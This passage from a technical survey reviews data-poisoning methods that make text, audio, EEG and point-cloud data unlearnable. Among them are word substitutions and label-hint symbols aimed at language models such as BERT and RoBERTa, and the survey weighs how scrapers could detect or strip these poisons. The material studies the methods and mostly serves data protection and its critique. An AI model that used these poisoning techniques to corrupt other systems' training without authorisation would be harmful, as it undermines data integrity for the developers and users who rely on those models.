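then scores every possible substitution. For a 19-word review and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, $A$ has 190,000 entries. The program sorts them and takes the lowest one that meets the constraints.

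The main constraint is that replacing a word should preserve the sentence's meaning, since a careless swap can turn "I love you" into "I the you". On SST-2, Li and colleagues accepted a replacement only if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the old word's (identical directions score 1). This loose limit allowed "award-winning" to replace "charming", which barely changes the meaning, but it also allowed a film's "humor and lightness" to become "humor and commander-in-chief". Raising the threshold to 0.9 gave "lovely" for "charming", but made the search much slower and the poison weak.

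The search was already so slow on AG News and SQuAD that the team dropped the constraint. They argued that replacing one word is unlikely to change the meaning of a longer text. This is doubtful for news, where replacing "wins" with "loses" reverses the result in a sports report.

The perturbation budget is therefore one word in about 19 on SST-2 (5%), one in 43 on AG News (2%) and one in more than 100 on SQuAD (under 1%). This is a smaller share of the input than image noise affects, since image noise changes every pixel, but each pixel can change by at most 8/255. On two of the three text datasets, nothing limited how much the replacement could differ from the original word.

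### The first step was enough

Li and colleagues used small networks as surrogates. For classification, they used an LSTM (a network that reads text one word at a time) with about 3.8 million parameters. For SQuAD, they used BiDAF, an LSTM-based question-answering network with about 2.5 million. They chose one set of substitutions on the untrained surrogate, then alternated between training it for 30 steps (10 on SQuAD) and choosing a new set until performance on clean test data stopped improving. This gave three sets for AG News and two each for SST-2 and SQuAD.

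Li and colleagues then trained fresh networks on each set. On all three datasets, the substitutions from the untrained surrogate were enough to make the text unlearnable. On SST-2 and AG News, they worked better than the final optimized ones. Alternating between optimizing the network and optimizing the noise, which is the core of the image method, seemed unnecessary.

However, the comparison covers only a short stretch of training. The last AG News set came from a surrogate trained for 60 steps, and the last SST-2 set from one trained for 30. On images, Huang and colleagues continued optimizing until the surrogate fitted nearly all the altered images. Longer optimization might have produced a different result on text.

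The substituted words explain the result. In the first set, five words made up between 91% and 100% of the substitutions in each AG News class, and no two classes shared a word. On SST-2, five words covered 60% of the negative reviews and 87% of the positive ones, again without overlap. Later sets were about as repetitive, but the classes began to share words. On SST-2, the overlap (shared words divided by all words in either class) rose from 0 to 0.36. The search had found a handful of label-specific words, the textual equivalent of a class-wise pattern, and further training made them less specific to each label.

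An untrained network probably produces such words because it treats all texts alike. With two classes, the gradient for a text is $(q-y)$ times the direction in embedding space that increases the network's output fastest, where $q$ is the predicted probability of "positive" and $y$ is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. An untrained network predicts about 0.5, so the factor is about −0.5 for every positive review and +0.5 for every negative one. If the direction also varies little between texts, all positive reviews get words from one end of the vocabulary along that direction, and negative reviews get words from the other end.

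Li and colleagues' loss figures fit this account. The untrained LSTM had a loss of 0.6931 on the original reviews, the same as a network that always predicts 0.5. Substituting the best available words lowered the loss to 0.6833, a drop of just over 1%, so the poison cannot have worked by leaving the surrogate with nothing to learn. It worked because the words were consistent within each class, the same property that MUGEN later rewarded directly on graphs.

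The first-order score had predicted a drop of only 0.0004, about a twenty-fifth of the real drop. In one example from a trained LSTM, it predicted a drop of 0.0012 when the loss fell by 0.37. The score generally gets the direction of the change right, which is enough for ranking, but it is useless for estimating the size.

SQuAD has no classes for words to match, so the search used the answer's position instead. Every substitution was within one word of the answer, and five words accounted for 98% of the substitutions. A network could find the answer by looking for one of those words, without understanding the question. A shortcut therefore does not need the fixed list of labels it had on images, as long as something in the text indicates the correct output.

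### An exclamation mark for good reviews

If a few label-specific words are enough, an owner can choose them by hand. Li and colleagues used the term *label hints* for one fixed symbol per class and *answer hints* for a symbol placed around the answer in a passage. Neither requires a surrogate model or access to other people's data. The optimized version needed both, and one round of substitutions took about four hours on AG News and more than ten on SQuAD.

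In the SST-2 example, positive reviews end in "!" and negative ones in "@". The sentence "This isn't a new idea." becomes "This isn't a new idea@", and a compliment about a film's humor ends in an exclamation mark instead of a full stop. A network trained on such reviews can get every label right from the last character. Most clean reviews end in a full stop, so the rule doesn't apply to them. The "!" is less conspicuous than the "@" but less reliable as a shortcut, because angry reviewers use exclamation marks too.

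The team tested the hints by fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models with 110 and 125 million parameters, which means continuing their training on a new task. The hints prevented BERT from learning sentiment from SST-2 and RoBERTa from learning question answering from SQuAD. Class symbols worked at the beginning, middle or end of a text. This was a harder test than those in most of the image studies because the models were pretrained, but it covered only the hand-made symbols. Li and colleagues tested the optimized substitutions on LSTMs and BiDAF, the same kinds of network used to produce them. Zhao and colleagues found that the substitutions lowered the average score of a much larger model, Qwen3-8B, by only 1.9 points.

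Owners can also protect a single class. Li and colleagues inserted the letter "a" into every "World" article in AG News and left the other three classes unchanged. A fine-tuned BERT then correctly classified 1.5% of clean "World" articles and 93% of articles in the other classes. Yu and colleagues got almost the same result when they protected one class of CIFAR-10. Random guessing would score 25%, so BERT had evidently learned that an article without the marker is not world news. It presumably relied on the odd placement of the "a", since the word is one of the most common in English.

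Both kinds of hint assume that owners know what the scraper will try to predict. People who post reviews can guess that someone will sort the reviews by sentiment. They also have to agree on the symbols, because if half of them used "!" for praise and half used it for complaints, the symbol wouldn't predict sentiment. Answer hints require owners to know the individual questions, and SQuAD contains over 100,000 of these about roughly 500 articles. The publisher of an article can't mark the answers to questions that nobody has written yet.

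### When some of the text is clean

Li and colleagues also altered only part of the training set. They first trained on the clean part alone. Then they added the rest of the texts, either with hints or in their original form, and measured how much the test score changed.

| Dataset | Coverage | Change from adding the texts with hints | Change from adding the same texts clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95% | +1 | +6 |
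| SST-2 | 90% | +1 | +4 |
| SST-2 | 80% | 0 | +2 |
| SQuAD | 80% | −9 | +12 |

On SST-2, the altered reviews add almost nothing to training, as with altered images, but a scraper hardly needs them. With only 5% of the reviews clean, BERT came within six points of the score it would reach with the whole set clean, because it had learned most of what the task requires in pretraining. The hints had a larger effect on SQuAD, where a model trained on the clean fifth of the data plus the passages with hints did worse than one trained on the clean fifth alone.

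According to the paper's abstract, the patterns work even if only a small proportion of users adopt them, but the lowest coverage in the table is 80%. The results support the narrower claim that a model learns little from a marked review. They don't show that a few marked reviews would impair a model trained on many clean ones.

Marked texts add so little because the model soon stops learning from them. When BERT trained on SST-2 with hints, its gradients shrank to almost nothing after about 250 steps. By then the symbol let it assign a probability close to 1 to the correct label, so the loss was close to zero and the weights stopped changing. Li and colleagues call this an "unlearnable state" and conclude that no information leaks from the text, but that can be true only after the model reaches this state. At a typical batch size of 32, 250 steps would cover 8,000 reviews, and BERT could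 learn something from them first. An LSTM trained on the first set of substitutions had near-zero gradients almost from the beginning, perhaps because it had no pretrained behavior to overcome.

### How easily a scraper could find the symbol

A symbol that appears in every positive review and no negative one is about the easiest pattern to detect in a dataset. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a simple test for words that are too closely tied to a label:

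$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $\hat p$ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and $p_0$ is the expected share if the word and the label were unrelated. For a symbol that always accompanies one of two equally common labels, $\hat p=1$ and $p_0=0.5$, so $z=\sqrt n$. With 3,000 marked reviews, $z$ is about 55. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at once with a strict correction for chance findings. The resulting threshold is about 5, which the symbol would pass after 25 reviews.

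The optimized substitutions are barely harder to detect. If 90% of the articles in an 800-article AG News class each contain one of five words, split evenly, and those words occur nowhere else, each word appears in 144 articles and has a $z$ of about 21.

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, used the same statistic to filter training data. They planted rare trigger words in 20% of the texts, and the filter caught every poisoned text in SST-2 and AG News. It wrongly discarded no clean texts from SST-2 and 3.6% of those from AG News. These attacks were backdoors with changed labels. If every text carried a hint, discarding all the marked texts would leave a scraper with no data. The scraper could instead delete the symbol, which would remove one punctuation mark from each review.

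Inspecting the trained network is another option. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) plants single-word shortcuts in real datasets and tests whether tools that rank words by their influence on a prediction can find them.

Li and colleagues concede that debiasing, the removal of misleading patterns from data or models, may defeat their hints. They argue that existing techniques mostly removed directions of meaning, such as gender, or whole biased examples, and did not identify individual symbols, but they tested none of these techniques. Because a constant symbol stands out so much, label hints seem to protect only against a scraper who never checks the data.

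The evidence for the optimized version is also thin. To save computation, the team used only 3,200 articles from AG News, which has 108,000 training items in He and colleagues' version, and 1,000 question–answer pairs from SQuAD. They acknowledge that 1,000 pairs are too few to train a good question-answering model, so the SQuAD result shows the poison making an already weak model worse. In *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024) later used this method to alter 3,200 of 96,000 AG News articles. They saw little effect on most of the larger models they tried, but no image poison would have done much at 3% coverage either.

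### Synonyms that raise the loss

Li and colleagues did not try error-maximizing substitutions, but *UPTON* (Wang, Le and Lee, 2022) had already tried them on authorship attribution, in which a model learns to recognize who wrote a text. The defender is a publishing platform that wants to protect anonymous writers, such as whistle-blowers, who have also published under their own names. The platform knows every author's label and holds everyone's texts, so it avoids the coordination problem of label hints.

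UPTON trains a BERT surrogate on the clean texts, then replaces words with synonyms, starting with the words that matter most to the prediction, until the surrogate predicts the wrong author. Each text keeps its correct author label. UPTON limits the changes with checks on meaning and sentence structure rather than a fixed number of words.

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the wrong author. The first accepts any wrong author. The second picks a random target author for each text. The third, their own, gives all texts by one author the same target, which is the most common wrong answer when the program attacks 100 of that author's texts without a target. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a RoBERTa model trained on the resulting texts.

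| Dataset | Clean | Any wrong author | Random target per text | One target per author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WJO (opinion articles) | 76.87 | 70.14 | 59.41 | 29.39 |
| IMDb10 (reviews) | 98.65 | 74.53 | 68.45 | 39.02 |
| IMDb62 (reviews) | 95.23 | 77.48 | 71.41 | 31.27 |
| Enron (emails) | 89.93 | 66.36 | 65.10 | 34.55 |

Using a single target per author did by far the most damage, probably because, as with Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted noise, a new model learns to attribute one author's habits to another. On images, though, the untargeted version had been just as strong. It may be weaker on text because synonym swaps that stop at the nearest wrong answer are too slight and too varied to form a consistent cue. The protection is incomplete, since the poisoned model still reached 31% on IMDb62, where guessing among the 62 authors would score under 2%.

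UPTON remained surprisingly effective when the scraper also had clean texts. With a quarter of the IMDb10 texts poisoned, RoBERTa's accuracy was 58.01% with one target per author and about 98–99% with the other two methods. Image poisons had lost most of their effect at 80% or 90% coverage. Training order may explain part of the difference, since the scenario assumes that the model is trained on the clean texts first, and later training on the poisoned ones can overwrite what it learned. The results are also somewhat erratic, with lower accuracy at 75% coverage (36.18%) than when every text was poisoned.

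The alterations can be hard to see. In one 60-word review, the single-target method changed only "very" to "really", while random targets changed eight words and turned "straight" into "true". A spelling corrector did not undo the damage, but this was an easy test because synonyms are correctly spelled. Paraphrasing the texts before training would have been a harder test.

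## Sound classifiers and time series, 2024

A sound recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, usually thousands per second, so its owner can change each value slightly, as with pixels. The same is true of other time series, such as heart traces and brain signals. Unlike pixels, these values are ordered in time, which affects how networks process them.

### What the network receives

Some sound classifiers take the raw waveform as input, but many others take mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of the sound's spectrum. To compute them, software boosts the high frequencies, cuts the recording into short frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then adds up the strengths in bands spaced roughly as human hearing separates pitches, and condenses the logarithms of these totals into a few numbers per frame. This processing removes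 fine detail from the waveform, so an alteration to the recording affects a network that uses MFCCs only if it changes the coefficients.

A recurrent network reads a series one step at a time and carries a memory forward, so a change at one step affects everything the network computes afterwards. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlearnable Examples For Time Series* that this effect can grow. Suppose the memory is a single number, equal to 0.9 times its previous value plus the new input. Raising one input by 0.05 still shifts the memory by 0.006 twenty steps later. If the factor is 1.1, the shift grows to 0.34. The best noise for one step therefore depends on the noise at other steps, and computing its gradient requires working back through the whole series.

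An early poison for sound classifiers avoided the classifier altogether. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *WaveFuzz*, pushed a recording's MFCCs as far as possible from their original values while keeping the waveform close:

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\|M(x+\delta)-M(x)\|_2+\alpha\|\delta\|_2.$$

Here $M$ computes the MFCCs and $\alpha$ sets the penalty on large alterations. The method resembles error-maximizing noise, except that it uses no labels and maximizes a distance between features instead of a loss.

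With 10% of the training clips altered, four networks trained from scratch lost between 2.5 and 7.9 points of accuracy. The share of clips altered made little difference, with one network losing 5.2 points at 0.5% and 6.6 at 10%. In a control run, random noise raised another network's accuracy by 2.8 points, so chance variation between runs may explain part of these effects. The alterations were also audible. Twenty volunteers judged 59.5% of the altered voice commands to be normal, compared with 94.5% of the originals, although they still understood about 90% of the altered commands.

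### PosCUDA's filtered patch

Gokul and Dubnov (2024), in *PosCUDA*, adapted CUDA's class-specific blur to sound and confined it to a short patch of each clip. A private key gives every class $c$ a position $p_c$ and a filter of 80 random weights, $f_{c,0},\dots,f_{c,79}$. The program takes the 240 values that start at that position, replaces each with a weighted sum of nearby values, and leaves the rest of the clip alone:

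$$x'_t=\sum_{j=0}^{79} f_{c,j}\,x_{t-j}\qquad\text{for } p_c\le t<p_c+240.$$

The patch lasts 15 milliseconds, or 1.5% of a one-second clip, at 16,000 measurements per second, the usual rate for the SpeechCommands dataset. The method needs no surrogate model.

The weights lie between 0 and a blur factor $b$, which Gokul and Dubnov set to 0.01 or 0.3. With $b=0.01$, the 80 weights add up to about 0.4, so even low frequencies lose more than half their strength and high ones almost vanish. With $b=0.3$, the weights add up to about 12, which makes low frequencies much louder. CUDA rescaled its filtered images to prevent such changes, but Gokul and Dubnov don't mention doing so. Without rescaling, the cue is as much a sudden drop or jump in volume as a blur.

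They tested PosCUDA on SpeechCommands, which has over 100,000 clips of 35 spoken words, and on the Free Spoken Digit Dataset (FSDD), which has about 3,000 recordings of the ten digits. The convolutional network (CNN) received waveforms and the LSTM received MFCCs. The table compares PosCUDA with a version that filters the whole clip. The original table swaps the two headings, but the accompanying text makes the order clear. Each pair of figures gives the clean test accuracy for $b=0.01$ and $b=0.3$.

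| Dataset | Network | Clean data | PosCUDA | Whole clip filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechCommands | CNN | 90.52% | 7.14% / 7.30% | 82.30% / 67.33% |
| SpeechCommands | LSTM | 90.74% | 18.32% / 12.12% | 84.63% / 12.95% |
| SpeechCommands | Transformer | 66.80% | 60.77% / 32.29% | 62.29% / 13.50% |
| FSDD | CNN | 90.89% | 15.51% / 10.04% | 47.10% / 29.80% |
| FSDD | LSTM | 96.00% | 32.44% / 22.78% | 45.67% / 42.11% |
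| FSDD | Transformer | 91.83% | 62.78% / 48.11% | 72.67% / 53.89% |

Random guessing would be about 3% accurate on SpeechCommands and 10% on FSDD. Changing just 1.5% of a clip lowered the CNN's accuracy nearly to those levels, and usually reduced it more than filtering the whole clip did.

When Gokul and Dubnov also added each class's patch to its test clips, the CNN scored 99.8%. When they gave each class's test clips another class's patch, accuracy was very low again. The network had therefore learned the patch instead of the words, as networks trained on CUDA's images had learned the blur. Gokul and Dubnov conclude that the network had learned both the filter and the position, but they swapped the two together, so their test cannot show whether it had learned one or both.

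The transformer, a network that compares all parts of its input with one another, resisted more, and Gokul and Dubnov don't explain why. It may have had trouble using the filter's position. On SpeechCommands with the stronger filter, it did better under PosCUDA (32.29%) than when the whole clip was filtered (13.50%), the opposite of the usual order. But on FSDD, PosCUDA did more damage to the transformer too, and the CNN, which also discards much of the information about position by pooling its results over time, was the most vulnerable network. This small transformer may instead have learned less from any cue, since it reached only 66.80% on clean SpeechCommands data.

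To assess sound quality, Gokul and Dubnov used the Fréchet audio distance (FAD). A pretrained network converts every clip into a list of numbers, and the score compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these lists for the original and altered datasets:

$$\text{FAD}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

Identical datasets score 0, and PosCUDA scored about 0.00056 on SpeechCommands and 0.00002 on FSDD. (The text also gives a figure a hundred times smaller than the one for FSDD.) These distances are bound to be small because the score averages over whole clips and datasets, and 98.5% of each clip is untouched. They are weak evidence of whether a listener would hear a click, and there was no listening test.

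### Noise on chosen stretches

Jiang and colleagues returned to optimized noise but let the owner choose which parts of a series to protect, such as one person's turns in a recorded conversation. A control vector $v$ contains 1 for the moments to protect and 0 for the others. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\rho}\Big|\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i\odot v_i),y_i\big)-\alpha\,\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x_i\odot(1-v_i)),y_i\big)\Big|,$$

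where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The first loss is for the series with noise on the protected moments, and the second is for the same series with those moments set to zero. With $\alpha=1$, as in the experiments, the protected part should be worth no more to the network than a blank.

Jiang and colleagues call this error-minimizing noise, but the objective can also raise the loss. If a network's loss is 0.6 on the original series and 1.5 with the protected part blanked out, the noise has to raise the loss to 1.5. If the owner protects the entire series, the target is the loss on an all-zero input, on which the network can only guess.

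The surrogate was a recurrent network with three hidden layers of 64 units. The noise could change each value by at most 5% of the largest value in its series, or 0.1 millivolts in a heart trace that peaks at 2 millivolts. Jiang and colleagues placed the noise on randomly chosen segments, each covering a tenth of the series, and used ten datasets ranging from heart traces to spoken Arabic digits. As baselines, they blanked out half of each series or covered half with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern designed to fool a trained network on many inputs.

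| Training data | Average clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84.3% |
| Half of each series blanked out | 70.2% |
| Universal adversarial noise on half | 27.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues' noise on 20% | 12.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues' noise on 50% | 7.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues' noise on 100% | 4.6% |

The accuracies reported for three two-class datasets look too low. Networks trained on fully altered data scored 8.8% on BirdChicken, 3.1% on Earthquakes and 4.9% on PowerCons. A scraper could reverse every answer and get 91.2%, 96.9% and 95.1%. On Earthquakes and PowerCons, that would beat networks trained on clean data, which scored 72.5% and 88.2%. Jiang and colleagues do not explain the figures, and a measurement error seems more likely than a poison that makes networks choose the wrong class so consistently.

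They also tried to stop networks from generating realistic series. They altered half of the examples in one class, trained a generator on that class, then trained a classifier on the generator's output and tested it on real data. Across eight datasets and two types of classifier, average accuracy fell from 70.7% to 6.8% with one generator and from 73.9% to 7.3% with the other. These drops are striking because half of the examples were clean, and image poisons lose most of their effect even when a much larger share of the data is poisoned. But the scores are again close to zero, so the same doubt applies.

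### Both recipes on brain recordings

A Chinese laboratory had already adapted error-minimizing noise to electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record electrical activity from the scalp, when Jiang and colleagues presented their method as the first for time series. Developers use EEGs to train brain–computer interfaces, for example to tell whether a person is imagining moving the left or right hand, but the recordings can also reveal who the person is. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *User Identity Protection in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, which first appeared in a journal in 2023, tried to hide the person's identity while keeping the imagined movement learnable. Average identification accuracy fell from 70.01% to about 20%.

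However, that test added noise to the test recordings as well. In *User-wise Perturbations for User Identity Protection in EEG-Based BCIs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, repeated the test with clean test recordings on three datasets and three networks. The older method gave good protection in only one of the nine combinations. On a dataset of 109 people, one network still identified 87.68% of the recordings, compared with 87.39% before.

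Chen and colleagues then compared four kinds of class-wise noise, treating each person as a class with one fixed noise pattern. The simplest pattern was random, and another was a square wave with a different sequence of highs and lows for each person. The error-minimizing pattern lowered the loss of an identification network, and the error-maximizing pattern raised the combined loss of three trained networks. The table averages the results over six datasets and three types of CNN, all tested on clean recordings.

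| Noise | Person identified | Interface task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.35% | 68.99% |
| Random | 12.58% | 67.94% |
| Square wave | 11.13% | 67.35% |
| Error-minimizing | 9.14% | 67.76% |
| Error-maximizing | 10.96% | 67.82% |

Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time on average, so all four patterns nearly removed the ability to recognize people. They reduced performance on the interface task by less than two points. As with images, error-minimizing and error-maximizing noise had the same effect. Even random noise worked, because a pattern repeated in all of a person's recordings becomes a reliable cue. The noise was fairly large, with a limit between 0.3 and 1 times the standard deviation of the person's signal, depending on the dataset and the kind of noise.

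This comparison is one of the few tests of error-maximizing noise outside images. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 works on keeping data out of models and removing it afterwards, lists error-maximizing methods only for images. PosCUDA did not test such noise, and the closest Jiang and colleagues came was the universal adversarial baseline.

### Hiding voices from speaker verification

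*HiddenSpeaker* (Zhang and Huang, 2024) used error-minimizing noise to raise the equal error rate of speaker-verification systems, which decide whether two recordings come from the same person. These systems are usually scored by this rate, which is measured at the setting where they wrongly accept strangers as often as they wrongly reject the right person. Guessing gives 50%.

The researchers found that optimizing the noise and the surrogate together was too slow, so they kept the surrogate fixed and optimized only the noise. To make the noise harder to hear, they added two penalties to the loss, for changes in the spectrum and for a drop in predicted intelligibility. No value in the waveform could change by more than 0.005, which is 0.5% of the maximum if the waveform uses the common range of −1 to 1. Altering all 148,641 training clips of VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews,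 took about three hours.

Noise computed without the penalties raised the equal error rate of four networks from about 5% to between 22.4% and 28.5%. Random noise raised it only to between 5.3% and 6.0%. The penalties increased the ratio of recording power to noise power from about 160 (a signal-to-noise ratio of 22 decibels) to about 450, but reduced the error rate of the worst-affected network only from 28.5% to 26.1%. Noise computed on that network also raised the error rates of the other three to between 23.5% and 26.4%. A single noise pattern per speaker, computed from one recording, was nearly as effective as separate noise for every clip.

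Zhang and Huang consider a system with an error rate above 20% a failure, and that rate would be too high for securing bank accounts. It is still well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the networks had learned something about voices. The speakers in the standard test set are absent from the training data, so the results show that the noise made the networks worse at comparing voices in general. Someone who altered their own recordings would care more about whether the system could recognize them, particularly if most other speakers' recordings were clean, but the experiments did not test that case.

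### Shifting, cutting and compressing

Zhang and Huang computed the noise for one fixed excerpt of each recording and trained the networks on the same excerpt, so the noise stayed in place. Developers usually train such networks on random excerpts and add background noise or echoes. Zhang and Huang left these conditions to future work.

Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that shifting the data in time can greatly weaken a poison. On one nine-person EEG dataset, such a shift raised a network's identification accuracy to 66.70% under plain error-minimizing noise. When they shuffled segments of the recordings while computing the noise, accuracy under the same shift was 30.56%. With error-maximizing noise, it was 24.06%. A common filter that compares each electrode with its neighbours cancelled the square wave if the wave had the same strength at every electrode, bringing accuracy back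 to 67.66%. Varying the strength between electrodes reduced accuracy to 12.57%. Adversarial training did little against any of the three designed patterns, although it had restored most of the accuracy on images.

PosCUDA's fixed positions look especially fragile. Gokul and Dubnov promise results with data augmentation but report only that adding random noise to the *test* clips did not help an attacker. A scraper would be more likely to change the training clips, for instance by shifting each one by a random amount. Averaging the volume of all clips in a class might also expose the patch, if it is much quieter or louder than its surroundings. Gokul and Dubnov concede that an attacker could cut the patch out of a long recording. Cutting it out of a one-second clip is harder without the key, because removing 35 separate 15-millisecond patches would delete about half of the sound.

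Neither the studies of sound and EEGs nor Jiang and colleagues tested whether compressing or resampling the altered recordings would restore accuracy. MP3 compression is the obvious counterpart to the JPEG compression that undid most image noise. It discards detail that people are unlikely to hear, which is where an owner would want to hide the noise, and many websites already compress uploaded sound.

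## Three-dimensional point clouds, 2024

A point cloud is an unordered set of points, each with x, y and z coordinates. Laser scanners on cars and depth cameras produce point clouds, and software can also sample them from the surface of a computer-drawn model. A classifier typically receives 1,024 points and predicts the object's class, such as chair or lamp. PointNet, one of the earliest neural networks for point clouds, processes each point separately and then keeps only the largest value of each feature across all points, so the order of the points doesn't affect the result.

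Coordinates can change by small amounts, as pixels can, so gradient steps work. It is harder to decide which changes count as small.

### Distance and visible shape

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Availability Attacks in 3D Point Clouds*, found that noise left obvious stray points even when the change to each coordinate was limited. Changing a pixel's colour value by 8/255 leaves the pixel in place, but changing a point's coordinates moves the point. If a point on a tabletop moves sideways along the surface, the table looks the same, but if it moves the same distance upwards, it becomes a visible speck above the table. A limit on each coordinate allows both moves.

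They preferred the Chamfer distance. For clouds $x$ and $x'$ with $n$ and $n'$ points, it is

$$D_C(x,x')=\frac1n\sum_{p\in x}\min_{q\in x'}\|p-q\|^2+\frac1{n'}\sum_{q\in x'}\min_{p\in x}\|q-p\|^2.$$

The Chamfer formula matches each point with the nearest point in the other cloud and averages the squared distances in both directions. The sideways slide adds little to the distance, because the point ends up close to other points on the table. However, averaging can make the distance insensitive to a single outlier. If one of 1,024 points moves 0.1 away from the surface, the Chamfer distance rises by only about 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues therefore also report the Hausdorff distance, which depends on the worst match.

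Many of their tests used ModelNet40, a set of computer-drawn objects in 40 classes with 9,843 training items. They scaled each cloud to fit in a box running from −1 to 1 on each axis. They judged alterations nearly invisible below a Chamfer distance of 0.001 and saw severe deformation above it. That distance corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.02 between matched points, or 1% of the box's width.

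### Why a distance penalty weakens the noise

A program can enforce a limit on each coordinate by clipping, as with pixels, but the Chamfer distance has no such simple rule, because the nearest pairs change as the points move. The usual alternative is to add the distance to the loss as a penalty with weight $\beta$. For error-minimizing noise, this gives

$$\min_\theta\min_\delta\;\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)+\beta\,D_C(x+\delta,x)\big].$$

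Zhu and colleagues show that the best solution may be to change almost nothing. Let $a_1$ be the lowest training loss that any network can reach on the clean clouds, and $a_2$ the lowest that it can reach when the owner may alter them freely. Leaving the clouds alone has a total cost of $a_1$, since the distance is zero. The optimum cannot cost more than that, and its classification loss cannot be lower than $a_2$. At most $a_1-a_2$ therefore remains for the penalty, so

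$$D_C\le\frac{a_1-a_2}{\beta}.$$

A deep network can usually fit its clean training set almost perfectly, so $a_1$ is close to zero, and $a_2$ cannot be negative. If the loss is exactly zero whenever the network classifies an item correctly, the optimal noise is zero. Image noise doesn't have this problem because changes within the 8/255 limit are not penalized.

Error-maximizing noise weakens for a different reason. Its objective is to raise the surrogate's loss, minus a penalty for moving points. If the loss counts only whether the surrogate is wrong, it can't rise any further after the first mistake, so the optimum is the smallest alteration that causes one. On images, Fowl and colleagues had needed noise that went far beyond that point. The proof is strict only for this all-or-nothing loss, since the usual cross-entropy loss keeps rising as the surrogate becomes more confident in its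 mistake.

### Pulling each class together

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, feature-collision error minimization (FC-EM), gives the noise a different loss from the surrogate's. The surrogate still learns to classify, but the noise tries to make clouds of the same class look alike to it and clouds of different classes look different. For cloud $j$ in a training batch $B$, the new loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{fc}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{k\in B,\;y_k=y_j}\exp\big(s(g_j,g_k)/t\big)}{\sum_{k\in B}\exp\big(s(g_j,g_k)/t\big)}.$$

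Here $g_j$ is the feature vector that the surrogate computes for the altered cloud, and $s$ is the cosine similarity between two such vectors. In PointNet, each vector has 1,024 numbers. The temperature $t$ is 0.1, so raising a similarity by 0.1 multiplies its term by about 2.7.

In a batch of two chairs and two lamps, a chair with a similarity of 0.8 to each of the other clouds has a loss of about 0.21. (The sum also includes its similarity of 1 with itself.) If the noise raises its similarity with the other chair to 0.9 and lowers its similarity with the lamps to 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.0005.

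The procedure alternates between training the surrogate and taking ten gradient steps on the noise, with the distance penalty still applied. During ordinary training, the feature-collision loss does not converge and even rises, so further steps can still improve the noise after the surrogate has fitted the data.

Zhu and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the size of the noise. Suppose that the noise lowers its own objective, penalty included, by $\Delta$, and that the feature-collision loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement. Then some cloud's noise must satisfy

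$$\|\delta\|_2\ge\frac{L-\sqrt{L^2-8\beta\Delta}}{4\beta},$$

which is about $\Delta/L$ when the penalty is weak. This rules out vanishing noise but doesn't show that the noise does any harm. The proof also assumes that no point moves more than half the distance between the two closest points in its cloud. Among 1,024 randomly sampled points, two usually lie very close together, so the noise in the experiments probably breaks this assumption.

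A second theorem concerns linear separability, the property that Yu and colleagues had found in image noise. A linear classifier has one row of weights per class and chooses the class whose row gives the highest score. The owner can make the data separable by pushing each cloud along its own class's row. If the rows point in similar directions, this also raises the scores of rival classes, and the push has to be larger. Let $\gamma$ be the highest cosine similarity between any two rows, and $\alpha$ the lowest loss that a linear classifier can reach on the clean data. Then noise with an average Chamfer distance of order

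$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

is enough. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces this bound by a factor of about six.

In support, Zhu and colleagues show that the last-layer rows are less similar on average with FC-EM than with ordinary error-minimizing noise. This support is indirect because the theorem covers a linear classifier that takes the coordinates as input, while the last layer of a deep network takes learned features. The theorem also uses the highest similarity instead of the average.

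### FC-EM against the image recipes

The table gives clean test accuracy on ModelNet40 in percent. The coordinate limit is 0.08, and the Chamfer distances are for noise made with PointNet.

| Alteration | Chamfer distance | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PCT | PointMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.70 | 93.06 | 92.64 | 92.02 | 93.84 |
| Error-minimizing, coordinate limit | 0.00297 | 82.98 | 82.41 | 80.72 | 80.31 | 72.20 |
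| Error-maximizing, coordinate limit | 0.00273 | 69.37 | 89.26 | 78.04 | 67.18 | 61.43 |
| Same, class-targeted | 0.00267 | 61.95 | 56.33 | 57.45 | 67.02 | 45.34 |
| Error-minimizing, distance penalty | 0.00017 | 86.22 | 87.52 | 85.21 | 80.96 | 85.86 |
| Error-maximizing, distance penalty | 0.00055 | 75.32 | 88.11 | 88.49 | 72.89 | 87.56 |
| Same, class-targeted | 0.00051 | 72.61 | 77.88 | 75.97 | 71.64 | 69.41 |
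| FC-EM | 0.00084 | 27.67 | 31.12 | 32.46 | 34.32 | 21.88 |

FC-EM is clearly the strongest, and it changes the clouds much less than noise under the coordinate limit does. It also works when the scraper's network differs from the surrogate. Accuracy stayed between 27.67% and 38.01% across all pairings of the first three networks.

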